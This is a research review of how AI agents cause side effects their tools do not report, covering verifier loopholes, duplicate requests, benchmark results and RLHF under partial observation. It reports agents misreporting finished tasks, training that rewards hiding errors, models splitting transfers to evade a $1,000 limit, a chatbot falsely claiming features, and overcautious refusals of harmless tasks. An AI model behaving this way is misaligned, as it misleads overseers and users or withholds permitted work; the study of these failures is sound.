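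### Penalties that stop useful work

Almost every action changes something, so a broad penalty on change may leave an agent with nothing worth doing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this is a serious risk where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. The penalty's weight, β, must be low enough for the agent to act but high enough to prevent harm, and that range can be narrow and hard to find safely. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Its total reward for finishing, after the penalty, was therefore 1 − β, and it never finished when β was above 1.

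The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, and no value of β corrects this. Doing nothing can be dangerous too, for example when an agent is driving a car.

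One reply is that the penalty discourages side effects without forbidding them, as with the omelette. This works when the designer can choose a sensible size for the penalty. Lindner and colleagues also propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single imagined futures, so that changes that would have happened by chance anyway cancel out. They also propose treating a large penalty as a reason to ask the designer. Asking seems the most practical of these for a language-model agent, though a penalty computed from readings won't lead the agent to ask about the store.

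Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents. As an agent works, the penalty's weight rises after an observed loss and falls otherwise, so an unreported loss would lower the weight just when the agent should be more careful.

### Scoring programs that miss extra changes

Most language-model agents have no explicit penalty for side effects. Their training and tests instead rely on a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the agent completed its task. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether the two verifiers detect unwanted changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses browser tasks in ServiceNow, a business software platform.

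Abrich edited each benchmark's own correct solution by hand to introduce one error, ran it, and checked the resulting data independently before the verifier graded it. When the edit omitted work or entered a wrong value, the verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs, and the other nine were harmless because the form already contained the right value. The verifiers were less reliable at catching extra changes.

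In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last change in 48 tasks. Most of the repeats added no data, but in six tasks the repeat created a duplicate and the run still passed. In three of these, the agent had to request money from colleagues after a dinner. The tests matched each new request to a person who owed money but didn't count the requests, so a run could pass even if one colleague received two. Adding a count made the tests reject all six duplicates and accept all six correct runs.

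In WorkArena, Abrich filled in a form field that the task had not mentioned. All 36 valid runs still passed when the verifier ran once, after submission. The verifier relied on a script in the web page to record extra changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which usually erased the record. Running it after every entry caught extra fields filled first, but missed all eight text or reference fields filled last. A copy of the verifier that kept the record outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs tested and accepted all 12 correct ones.

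Missing information only partly explains the WorkArena result, because the verifier could have read the extra value in the saved form. In AppWorld, the database held all the evidence, but the tests didn't use it. The audit also doesn't show that agents cause side effects because they lack feedback, since Abrich planted the errors and trained no agent. However, a reward computed from such incomplete checks would be the same with or without the duplicate. Other tests, such as BeSafe-Bench, examine how agents themselves behave.

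Agents sometimes repeat payment requests without anyone planting the error. Abrich looked at 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request and found that 29 sent the same request twice. In six of these, the database contained two identical requests. All 29 runs failed their tests, so none benefited from the loophole.

### Repeating a request that is still on its way

An agent may repeat a request because it can't tell whether the first one worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies this with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. Li injected faults into the services and compared each agent's actions with a complete ledger of what had happened. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, and most of the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The table shows how often six frontier models caused a duplicate.

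| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect | A server error | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | A normal success message | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the agents usually read the data back, saw that the action had worked, and stopped. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18 percent of these runs. All the models had access to the information, so the difference in these runs was whether they checked it.

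The same check finds nothing if the request is still on its way. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem in general. Suppose a pump command, "dispense 5 ml", times out. The command may be lost, or it may be delayed and run an hour later. If it is lost, the agent must eventually send it again to complete the task, say after ten minutes. Every reading up to then is the same in both cases, so the agent will also resend a command that was only delayed, and the flask will receive 10 ml.

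Missing feedback caused this difficulty, but the agents didn't have to resend the request, because they could ask a simulated human operator who knew what had happened. Agents that never sent it again caused a duplicate in only about 1 percent of 84 late-arrival runs. Duplicates were less common for services with no way to read data back (13 percent) than for services with one (28 to 31 percent). Agents that couldn't read data back asked the operator in 87 percent of runs affected by a fault, while those that could trusted a reading that could not yet show the effect.

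Waiting before checking helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even assuming a maximum delay of an hour gave the right result in only 84 percent.

A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it sends the request again. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98 percent of runs affected by a fault, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Keys also prevent double delivery, in which a second copy of a request arrives without any action by the agent, so later feedback could not prevent it.

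A pump driver could accept keys for doses in the same way, but it would have to verify that the first dose had been delivered. If the line was blocked and the driver marked the dose as complete because the motor had turned, it would reject a repeat request even though the dose had never reached the flask.

The agents rarely noticed the side effects they had caused. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate.

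### When looking removes an option

Free information can't make a decision worse on average, as long as obtaining it leaves the agent's options unchanged. That condition fails when a measurement uses up the sample. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) used 60 short stories about time travel to test whether agents account for this.

In each story, the agent can read some records and then travel back once to change the past. Under one rule, reading only provides information, while under the other, the agent can no longer change anything it has read about. In one story, a dance will take place only if a dragon head was on the van and the dancers go to the right gate. The agent needs to read a notice to learn which gate is right. The head is left behind 7 times in 10, and a photograph shows whether it was. If the agent reads the notice but doesn't look at the photograph, it can go back and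 load the head itself, and success is certain. If it looks at the photograph first, the chance of success under the second rule falls to 30 percent.

Five models played 20,520 episodes, and a program calculated the best choice at each step. In 30 of the stories, the best policy was to leave one record, the trap, unread. The table gives percentages of episodes for those stories.

| Model | Read the trap when reading was harmless | Read it when reading removed an option | Read it when a note named what it locked | Succeeded when reading removed an option, without notes |
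|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 0 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 4 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 12 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 0 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 81 | 45 |

The best policy succeeded in 91 percent of the same episodes. The rule told the agents in advance what reading would do, so missing feedback did not cause the losses. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet also seemed to understand the rule. After reading a trap, they gave up the blocked change, though Sonnet sometimes tried it while predicting that it would fail. In one story, Haiku worked out that it had a 60 percent chance of success if it acted at once and described how reading could ruin the task, but it still read the record.

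For these three models, trap reads fell to between 1 and 6 percent when every record had a general reminder under it that reading the record could make some changes impossible. Giving the same reminder once, in the rule, removed only a third to a half of trap reads. The stories are artificial, and real instruments seldom come with such a clear rule, so an agent in a laboratory may have to work out the consequences of a measurement as well as remember them. Zhang suggests putting the reminder in each tool's description but did not test this, and notes that such effect hints made no measurable difference in a benchmark by Kovalenko and Redchych.

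## Do agents avoid harms that their tools do not report?

An agent can know about a harm without ever receiving a report of one, because its training text describes burns, leaks and lost data. But to avoid such a harm, as in the example of the storeroom without sensors, it needs three abilities:

- **Knowing** in the abstract that a kind of act is dangerous, for example that heat spoils reagents.
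- **Noticing** that the present situation is such a case, because there are reagents behind this vent.
- **Acting** on it, by choosing the vent that costs more.

Missing tool feedback mainly affects whether an agent notices a danger. Its knowledge of dangers comes largely from training, and an agent that recognises a danger may still carry on. Most safety tests record only whether harm occurred, so they can't show whether the agent didn't know about the danger, didn't notice it, or noticed it and carried on.

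### A laser that must not lase

In *I Gave Claude a Laser*, a physicist also used the laser diode and light meter to give Claude Opus 4.5 a safety problem. Claude controlled the current and had to estimate the threshold at which the diode starts to lase, roughly 12 milliamperes, without reaching it. One prompt warned that the laser could injure the eyes of people in the room. The meter reported the light that could cause an injury, but no tool would have reported the injury itself.

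In six runs, Claude had to write a safety plan first. The plans were sound. One called for starting at zero and treated a reading in milliwatts as a sign of lasing. But Claude then began with a step of 20 to 100 milliamperes, and the diode lased in five of the six runs. In one run, Claude read 6.14 milliwatts and took this for the normal background level, although it knew in the abstract that such a reading was a warning sign.

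Better feedback could not have prevented the first violation in these runs, because a first step of 20 milliamperes crosses the threshold before Claude has any reading to learn from. Claude needed to choose a smaller first step.

Stronger warnings made no difference. Claude deliberately stayed below the threshold in only one run, where the prompt gave the correct voltage, the usual current range for such diodes (5 to 20 milliamperes) and a sign of lasing (more than 0.5 milliwatts). It started at 1 milliampere, took smaller steps as the light increased, and stopped at 0.385 milliwatts. In another run, the prompt gave the 0.5 milliwatt limit but not the current range. Claude recognised that the diode was lasing and reduced the current, but then crossed the threshold twice more. These are single runs, but they suggest that the limit helped Claude notice the danger and the current range helped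 it plan ahead.

### Spotting a danger and handling it

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated Android phones, where the same instruction could be harmless or risky depending on what was on the phone. For example, an agent asked to share a picture over Bluetooth might find an ordinary photo or one showing credit card details. Asking for the user's consent also counted as a refusal. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 had the best balance of safety and usefulness, but no agent refused more than 70 percent of the risky everyday tasks.

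With three models from 2024, the researchers also took the risky content out of the task and asked about it directly.

| Model | Detected the risk when asked | Handled the risk as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80% | 82% |

One way to read these figures is to treat avoiding harm as a chain:

P(avoid) = P(know) × P(notice | know) × P(act | know and notice)

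Asking an agent directly about a risk tests whether it knows about the risk and can notice it in easy conditions. If GPT-4o handled only risks that it could detect when asked, it handled about 39 percent of those (0.36 ÷ 0.92). For the other 61 percent, it either didn't notice the risk during the task or noticed it and didn't act on it. This assumption doesn't hold for Gemini, which handled more risks than it detected, so an agent must sometimes refuse for other reasons.

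When Lee and colleagues required agents to write down safety considerations before planning, the agents sometimes ignored what they had just written. This is some evidence that agents can identify a danger and still fail to act on it. But the agents' observations included the risky content in all these tasks, so the results don't show how agents handle dangers that their tools don't report.

### The same request with and without tools

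*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger transfer to avoid the limit. Each model received the same requests with and without a tool for making transfers. Without the tool, a model could break the rules only in its advice. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a violation.

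| Type of request | Llama, advice only | Llama, with tool | Mistral, advice only | Mistral, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Supposed order from an administrator | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. The prompt contained both the rule and the amount, so the model seems to have recognised the problem and failed to act on it. Requests that needed arithmetic are harder to interpret, because a model may have miscalculated the amount.

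The paper's abstract says both models complied perfectly without tools, but without them Mistral gave prohibited advice in up to 18 percent of cases. In emergencies, Mistral's violation rate was the same with and without the tool. The comparison also can't measure the effect of having tools exactly, because giving prohibited advice and making a prohibited transfer are different acts.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The bank carried out prohibited transfers in one version and blocked them in another, but Yu and colleagues gave the models the same observations in both. The models ran without random variation, so they should have behaved the same way in both versions. But Llama attempted a violation in 82 percent of the arithmetic cases when the bank blocked transfers, and completed one in 41 percent when the bank allowed them. The paper attributes the difference to blocking,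 but blocking can't explain the lower figure, because that version blocked nothing.

### Finishing the task and causing harm

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks in four environments: working copies of websites, simulated phones, simulated rooms where a model plans physical chores, and a simulated robot arm that a model controls from camera images. GPT-5 rewrote existing tasks so that an ordinary request could lead to harm, such as leaked data, lost money or physical injury, even though nobody in the tasks had bad intentions.

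A violation counted only if the agent's action changed the environment, so a risky plan that had no effect did not count. Fixed rules decided some cases, and GPT-5 judged others from records of what the agent had done. GPT-5 also wrote tasks and was one of the agents tested.

| Environment | Agent | Finished safely (%) | Finished but caused harm (%) | No violation, finished or not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
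| Websites | GPT-5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Websites | AWM (using GPT-5) | 11 | 14 | 30 |
| Phones | GPT-4-1106-Preview | 19 | 8 | 79 |
| Phones | GPT-5 | 17 | 7 | 68 |
| Phones | AutoGLM | 1 | 1 | 42 |
| Rooms | GPT-5 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| Rooms | Qwen3-VL Instruct | 26 | 32 | 31 |
| Rooms | Qwen3-VL Thinking | 18 | 24 | 32 |
| Rooms | InternVL3.5 | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| Rooms | RoboBrain2.0 | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| Robot arm | OpenVLA | 30 | 20 | 59 |
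| Robot arm | OpenVLA-OFT | 35 | 22 | 53 |
| Robot arm | π0.5 | 14 | 10 | 52 |

In the simulated rooms, GPT-5 finished 66 percent of its tasks and broke a safety condition in about 62 percent of those it finished. The best agent in any environment, OpenVLA-OFT, finished 35 percent of its tasks safely.

The last column partly measures competence. Agents on phones often had high safety rates because they rarely got far enough to do harm. GPT-5 scored below the much older GPT-4-1106-Preview there partly because it began producing badly formatted commands in long tasks. These led to repeated, pointless taps, which could count as unsafe.

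In the simulated rooms, Li and colleagues also separated conditions that applied during a task from those that applied at its end. Qwen3-VL Instruct met 74 percent of the final conditions but only 9 percent of those that applied during the task. A person or agent checking only the final state of the room would have missed most of the model's violations. GPT-5 met 45 percent of the final conditions and 49 percent of those that applied during the task.

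The benchmark shows that finishing a task and avoiding harm often do not coincide, but it doesn't show how much missing feedback contributes to this, because it never varies the feedback for the same agent and task. The planners in the simulated rooms received images, a list of objects and a description of the layout. The robot-arm models received only images, yet they had higher safety rates. Their tasks and training also differed, so this isn't evidence that receiving less information makes an agent safer.

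### Planning at once or step by step

The benchmark *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) compares agents with and without replies from the environment on 150 simulated household tasks. Most of the tasks require an agent to meet several conditions at once. For example, it has to make toast, put it on a plate and also turn off the toaster. Thirty of the tasks are harmful instructions that the agent should not follow.

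The agents ran on GPT-4.1-Mini and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025. They either wrote a whole plan in advance or chose one step at a time and received the simulator's reply after each. On one set of 50 tasks, GPT-4.1-Mini's safety rate was 32 percent with advance plans and 58 percent with step-by-step planning. On the other 100 tasks, the rates were 8 and 24 percent.

The simulator's replies may have helped mainly by showing the agent which actions were possible, so this result may not show that feedback makes agents safer. Only 21 of the 50 advance plans in the first set could run, and a plan that couldn't run did not count as safe. Of the 21 that ran, 16 were safe. A test of unreported harm would keep the simulator's replies and remove only the information about the hazard.

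Sadhu and colleagues also removed the safety guidelines from the prompt. When GPT-4.1-Mini had to reason before each step, this lowered its safety rate on the 50 tasks from 60 to 28 percent and its task success from 60 to 44 percent. When a stronger model criticised the agent's first attempt and the agent tried again, safety fell only from 74 to 70 percent. General rules helped these agents even though they did not make the simulator's replies more informative.

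### Harm from something left undone

The toaster can also cause harm if the agent forgets it. No tool returns an error in that case, because a call that the agent never makes has no result. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such omissions in programming. They use the term *obligation* for an action that safety requires and the agent has not yet performed, such as deleting a secret key after using it.

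The first analysis covered working code that agents wrote on a benchmark with separate tests for function and safety. GLM-5.3's working solutions failed the safety tests 81 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the causes and found that 57 percent of all these working solutions omitted a required action and 30 percent took a forbidden one, with some doing both. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46 and 34 percent.

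In one case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The model stopped after the functional tests passed, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could still work. The test results were accurate, but the tests checked only whether the feature worked.

Other models also had trouble finding omissions. The researchers gave 14 models 240 records of agents at work, half of which contained unfulfilled obligations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49 percent of the obligations. Three safety-monitoring models found at most 6 percent, perhaps because their training concentrates on forbidden acts. Five of the stronger models found an average of 43 percent when four or fewer actions followed the earliest obligation, but 25 percent when more than sixteen did. If the same is true of equipment, an agent is more likely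 to forget a valve it opened an hour ago than one it has just opened.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether reminders help. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B attempted 186 programming tasks, and the researchers intervened when it first tried to stop.

| Reminder before stopping | Code that works | Code that works and is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 12 |
| A general request to recheck safety | 50 | 15 |
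| Claude Opus 4.8's list of missing actions | 48 | 23 |
| A list from a model trained to find obligations | 50 | 28 |

The agent had not seen anyone misuse its code, but it could often fix the problem once it knew which action was missing. Its failure to notice the missing action was therefore a large part of the problem. Even with the best reminders, 20 of the 39 solutions that had worked but been unsafe still worked but were unsafe. The reminder lists may have omitted the relevant action, or the agent may have failed to carry it out.

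### The cost of asking

An agent can also be too cautious. QuEra's experiments stayed paused overnight because Claude often waited for human approval before steps it judged even slightly risky. According to noze, the team still preferred too much caution to too little.

The loss can be estimated roughly. In one part of the project, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, so at that rate an eight-hour pause would cost about 180 experiments. Waiting is worthwhile if

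p × H > C

where p is the chance that the step causes harm, H is the cost of the harm, and C is the cost of waiting. QuEra values the equipment under the agent's control at about $700,000. If a lost night cost $7,000 (an invented figure), waiting would make sense only if the step had more than a 1 percent chance of destroying the equipment. Hardware interlocks lower p, so they also reduce the need to ask.

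An agent that asks before acting can learn from the answer that its estimate of p was too high, but it gets no such correction if it goes ahead and causes an unreported harm.

Some cautious models do not distinguish well between risky and harmless tasks. In the phone tests, Phi-4 refused 67 percent of the risky everyday tasks, but it also refused 73 percent of the harmless ones and completed only 3 percent of them. With the prompt that asked for safety considerations, GPT-4o's refusals of risky tasks rose from 6 to 36 percent, while its completion of harmless tasks fell only from 84 to 82 percent. OpenAI's o1 refused 86 percent of a set of risky tasks with the same prompt, but it took about 26 seconds per response, compared with about 5 for GPT-4o.

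### Must an agent witness harm to avoid it?

Agents can avoid harms they have never seen. The programming agent corrected its code after a reminder, and the phone agents refused some risky requests before any damage occurred. The argument for letting agents witness harm is that experience corrects their beliefs. An agent that has vented into the storeroom a hundred times without a complaint may conclude that doing so is safe, and only a report of the spoiled reagents would show otherwise. But relying on experience means letting the harm happen at least once, so it is a poor way to learn about harms such as eye injuries.

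A fairer test would keep the model, task and hazard the same and vary only whether the tools report the harm. Researchers would also ask the model beforehand whether it knows the danger. None of the experiments above does both. At Genentech, where Claude kept stirring a foaming sample, asking beforehand would have helped explain why. Anthropic writes that researchers had to guide Claude to recognise the problem as physical, which suggests a failure to notice, but noze writes that Claude did not know the physics. Nobody reports having asked Claude, away from the task, whether repeated mixing makes foam worse.

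The opposing view is that general knowledge and fixed rules are enough. How well a rule works without feedback depends on what the agent has to observe to follow it. An agent can obey "Never set the current above 5 milliamperes" without a light meter, because the rule concerns its own command. To obey "Never let the diode lase", it must take a reading and interpret it correctly. "Never injure anyone" also requires knowing who is in the room.

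Rules about commands are therefore best suited to preventing unreported harms, but someone has to know the safe number in advance. The physicist's successful prompt came close to giving Claude the answer. The agent also has to obey the rule, and both models broke the $1,000 limit, which was a rule about commands.

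## What does training teach an agent whose evaluator sees only the log?

Whether an agent obeys a rule such as the $1,000 limit depends partly on what its training rewarded. Training can reward only what reaches the *evaluator*, the person or program that scores the agent's work. If the agent runs a pump, the evaluator may receive only a log with the line "OK", and would then have no more information about the flask than the agent does.

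*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns people's judgements into a reward in three steps. People compare pairs of runs and pick the better one in each pair. A program then fits a *reward model*, which gives every run a number, so that the preferred runs tend to get the higher numbers. Finally, developers adjust the agent's weights so that it produces runs with high numbers. The standard method assumes that a person choosing between runs τ and τ′ picks τ with probability

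σ(k · (G(τ) − G(τ′))), with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

G is the *return*, the total reward a run is really worth, and k measures how reliably the person picks the better run. If people see everything that happened and choose this way, enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't change the best policy.

### Scoring a belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when people see only part of each run. An evaluator who receives the observations O(τ), such as a log, forms a belief B(τ′ | O(τ)) about which run τ′ produced them, and then scores the average return under that belief:

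G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′), summed over all runs τ′

Training therefore maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the runs that a policy produces, instead of J, the average of G. The evaluator can misjudge a run in either direction:

- **Overestimation error:** E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))
- **Underestimation error:** E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs of a policy π. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing π with a reference policy π_ref, which in their main result is a truly optimal one:

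- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overrates the policy by more, and the policy gets a better score.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates the policy by less, but the true result is worse.

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because informing the evaluator is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

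By the main theorem, if training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't get the top score, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the definition J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. A policy with a lower J but a higher J_obs than the optimal one must have more overestimation (Ē⁺), less underestimation (Ē⁻), or both.

### When hiding an error pays

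In the paper's first example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also try with error messages switched off, in which case a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. A hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user minds it slightly more than an open one.

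A log that mentions only the driver is now ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure. Let q be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, and p the probability that the installation works. The table gives each policy's true return and the return the evaluator believes it has.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True, p = 0.5 | Believed, q = 0.5 | True, p = 0.1 | Believed, q = 0.9 |
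|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With even odds of success, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but training selects hiding, which looks better by a full point. An open failure leaves a run worth −4. When the log is silent, the evaluator averages 1 (the agent stopped) and −5 (it hid a failure), and arrives at −2. In general, hiding beats logging in the evaluator's eyes when

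q < 5 ÷ (5 + h)

where h is the extra cost of hiding a failure. Here h is 1, so the limit is about 83 percent. An evaluator who thinks that a silent log probably conceals a failure may still reward the agent for hiding it.

### When the agent pays to look diligent

The right-hand columns show an installation that will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the driver. But this evaluator is very suspicious and rates a silent log at −4.4. It rates an attempt with full logging at −2.5, because it can see that the agent hid nothing. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent makes a nearly hopeless attempt instead of doing nothing and lowers the true score by 3.5 points.

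A more trusting evaluator wouldn't solve the problem, because hiding earns the most reward again once q falls below 83 percent. When p is between zero and one third, no value of q leads training to the best policy. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, but a hidden attempt leaves it only when the installation fails.

A second example reverses the meaning of silence. The agent has installed Python, a programming language, and can add NumPy, its numerical package. By default the log records only failures, so silence may mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth −1. A verbose mode also records successes, but it lowers the value of a success to 4 because the user doesn't want the extra text. If the installation is equally likely to succeed or fail, a quiet attempt is worth 2 more than stopping, and a verbose attempt is worth 1.5 more.

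Training never teaches the agent to attempt the work in quiet mode. If the evaluator reads a silent log as success 90 percent of the time, the agent gets 4.5 points for skipping the work. The agent does better by using verbose mode only when that figure is below 30 percent. The agent that skips NumPy resembles the agents in Advani's study that declared a task complete without trying to change anything, although nobody has shown that those agents learned to do so in this way.

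### No intention to deceive

The definitions refer only to returns and the evaluator's errors, so an agent can meet them without intending to mislead anyone. Lang and colleagues tested their examples with a program that learned one number for each state from a simulated evaluator's choices, then calculated which actions led to the highest total. The program had nothing that could count as a wish to deceive, but it hid errors where the formula predicted, although it departed from the prediction in four of the settings tested in the NumPy example.

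The theory assumes only that training strengthens whatever the evaluator scores highly. An agent might also alter the measurement deliberately, but the theory doesn't depend on that.

### What the theory assumes about the evaluator

The evaluator in the theorems has a belief about complete runs, calculates average returns from it, and chooses between runs using the formula given earlier. Lang and colleagues accept that people don't do this. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

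The belief also stays fixed while the agent changes. If an agent hides every failure, a silent log always means a failed attempt, so an evaluator who knew the policy would set q to 1. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, J_obs equals J, so the problem disappears. People who score thousands of logs presumably learn something about the agent's habits, but they don't know its exact policy.

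Two further assumptions of the theory fit language-model agents less well. The first is that the log depends only on the state of the world. A language-model agent often writes the report that the evaluator reads, which gives it more ways to look good. The second is that the agent sees the full state, which an agent running a pump does not.

An agent that sees little of what its actions do can still learn to make worse choices. In a hypothetical laboratory, one pump has a flow meter and blocks in one run out of ten. Another only counts motor turns and blocks in one run out of five. An evaluator who counts every logged "OK" as a success gives the first pump an average score of 0.9 and the second a score of 1, because the second logs "OK" even when its line is blocked. Training therefore favours the pump that blocks more often, even though the agent never finds out which lines were blocked.

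### If the evaluator's belief is known

Developers who knew what an evaluator believes after each log could in principle correct for it. They would look for a return function whose averages under those beliefs explain the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices then determine G up to an added constant and any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

The operator B averages returns over the evaluator's beliefs, and ker B contains every change to the returns that this averaging cancels out. The set im Γ contains the return functions that some reward on individual states could produce. The paper calls the overlap between ker B and im Γ the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the evaluator's choices provide enough information to find the best policy.

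Unlike the NumPy example, the CUDA example is ambiguous, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward model could overvalue success with the messages off, undervalue success with them on, and still match every choice. An agent trained on that reward model would hide errors again.

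Standard RLHF led to a suboptimal policy in all four test settings. The corrected method found the optimal policy in three of them and failed in the CUDA setting with even odds. It succeeded in the other CUDA setting even though ambiguity remained there, which the researchers attribute to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the evaluator's belief cause only small errors in G. In practice, the evaluator's belief is hard to determine, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated run.

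*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler change, showing the reward model only what the evaluator saw. In the standard set-up, the reward model gets the full run and may link the evaluator's choices to details the evaluator never saw. Removing this mismatch could in theory produce a reward model that later scores complete runs properly. If the model continues to get only logs, it would still reward whatever looks good in them.

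*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about training agents to report what they know. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every robustly capable agent (roughly, one that does well across the training situations) ends up giving the answer the evaluator would believe. The same may happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, because an honest agent and one that imitates the evaluator get identical scores until the evaluator's first mistake.

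### Consequences that come after the score

An evaluator may see everything that has happened so far and still score the work too early. If reagents spoil overnight, an evaluator scoring the work that evening can account for the damage only by predicting it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system's words can influence that prediction, so training on immediate feedback rewards the system for raising people's hopes. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out, and the evaluator sees this outcome before scoring.

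They tested it on chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products, but only the chatbot can see the list of features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and acted as the evaluator. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

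| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, although they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, a chatbot trained this way said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that no option met the requirement.

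A study with 200 people, using prepared replies from two versions of Llama-3-8B, gave similar results. Participants rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirement. The first ratings were nearly the same, at 3.74 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After participants learned the outcome, the rating fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot and barely changed for the second, at 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent for the first chatbot and 23 percent for the second.

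An evaluator needs more hindsight when consequences arrive slowly. Liang and colleagues show that if the evaluator sees the next N steps and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the unseen future can change the comparison between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference. For 50 steps, that limit is about 0.5 percent when γ = 0.9 and about 60 percent when γ = 0.99. In the second case, slow damage, such as that from a leak behind the bench, could easily fall outside the simulation.

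### A simulation can share the agent's mistake

But the simulator may be wrong in the same way as the agent. In the storeroom example, if neither accounts for the reagents, the simulated future shows a cool room and no damage, and the evaluator gives the agent the highest score for venting heat into the storeroom.

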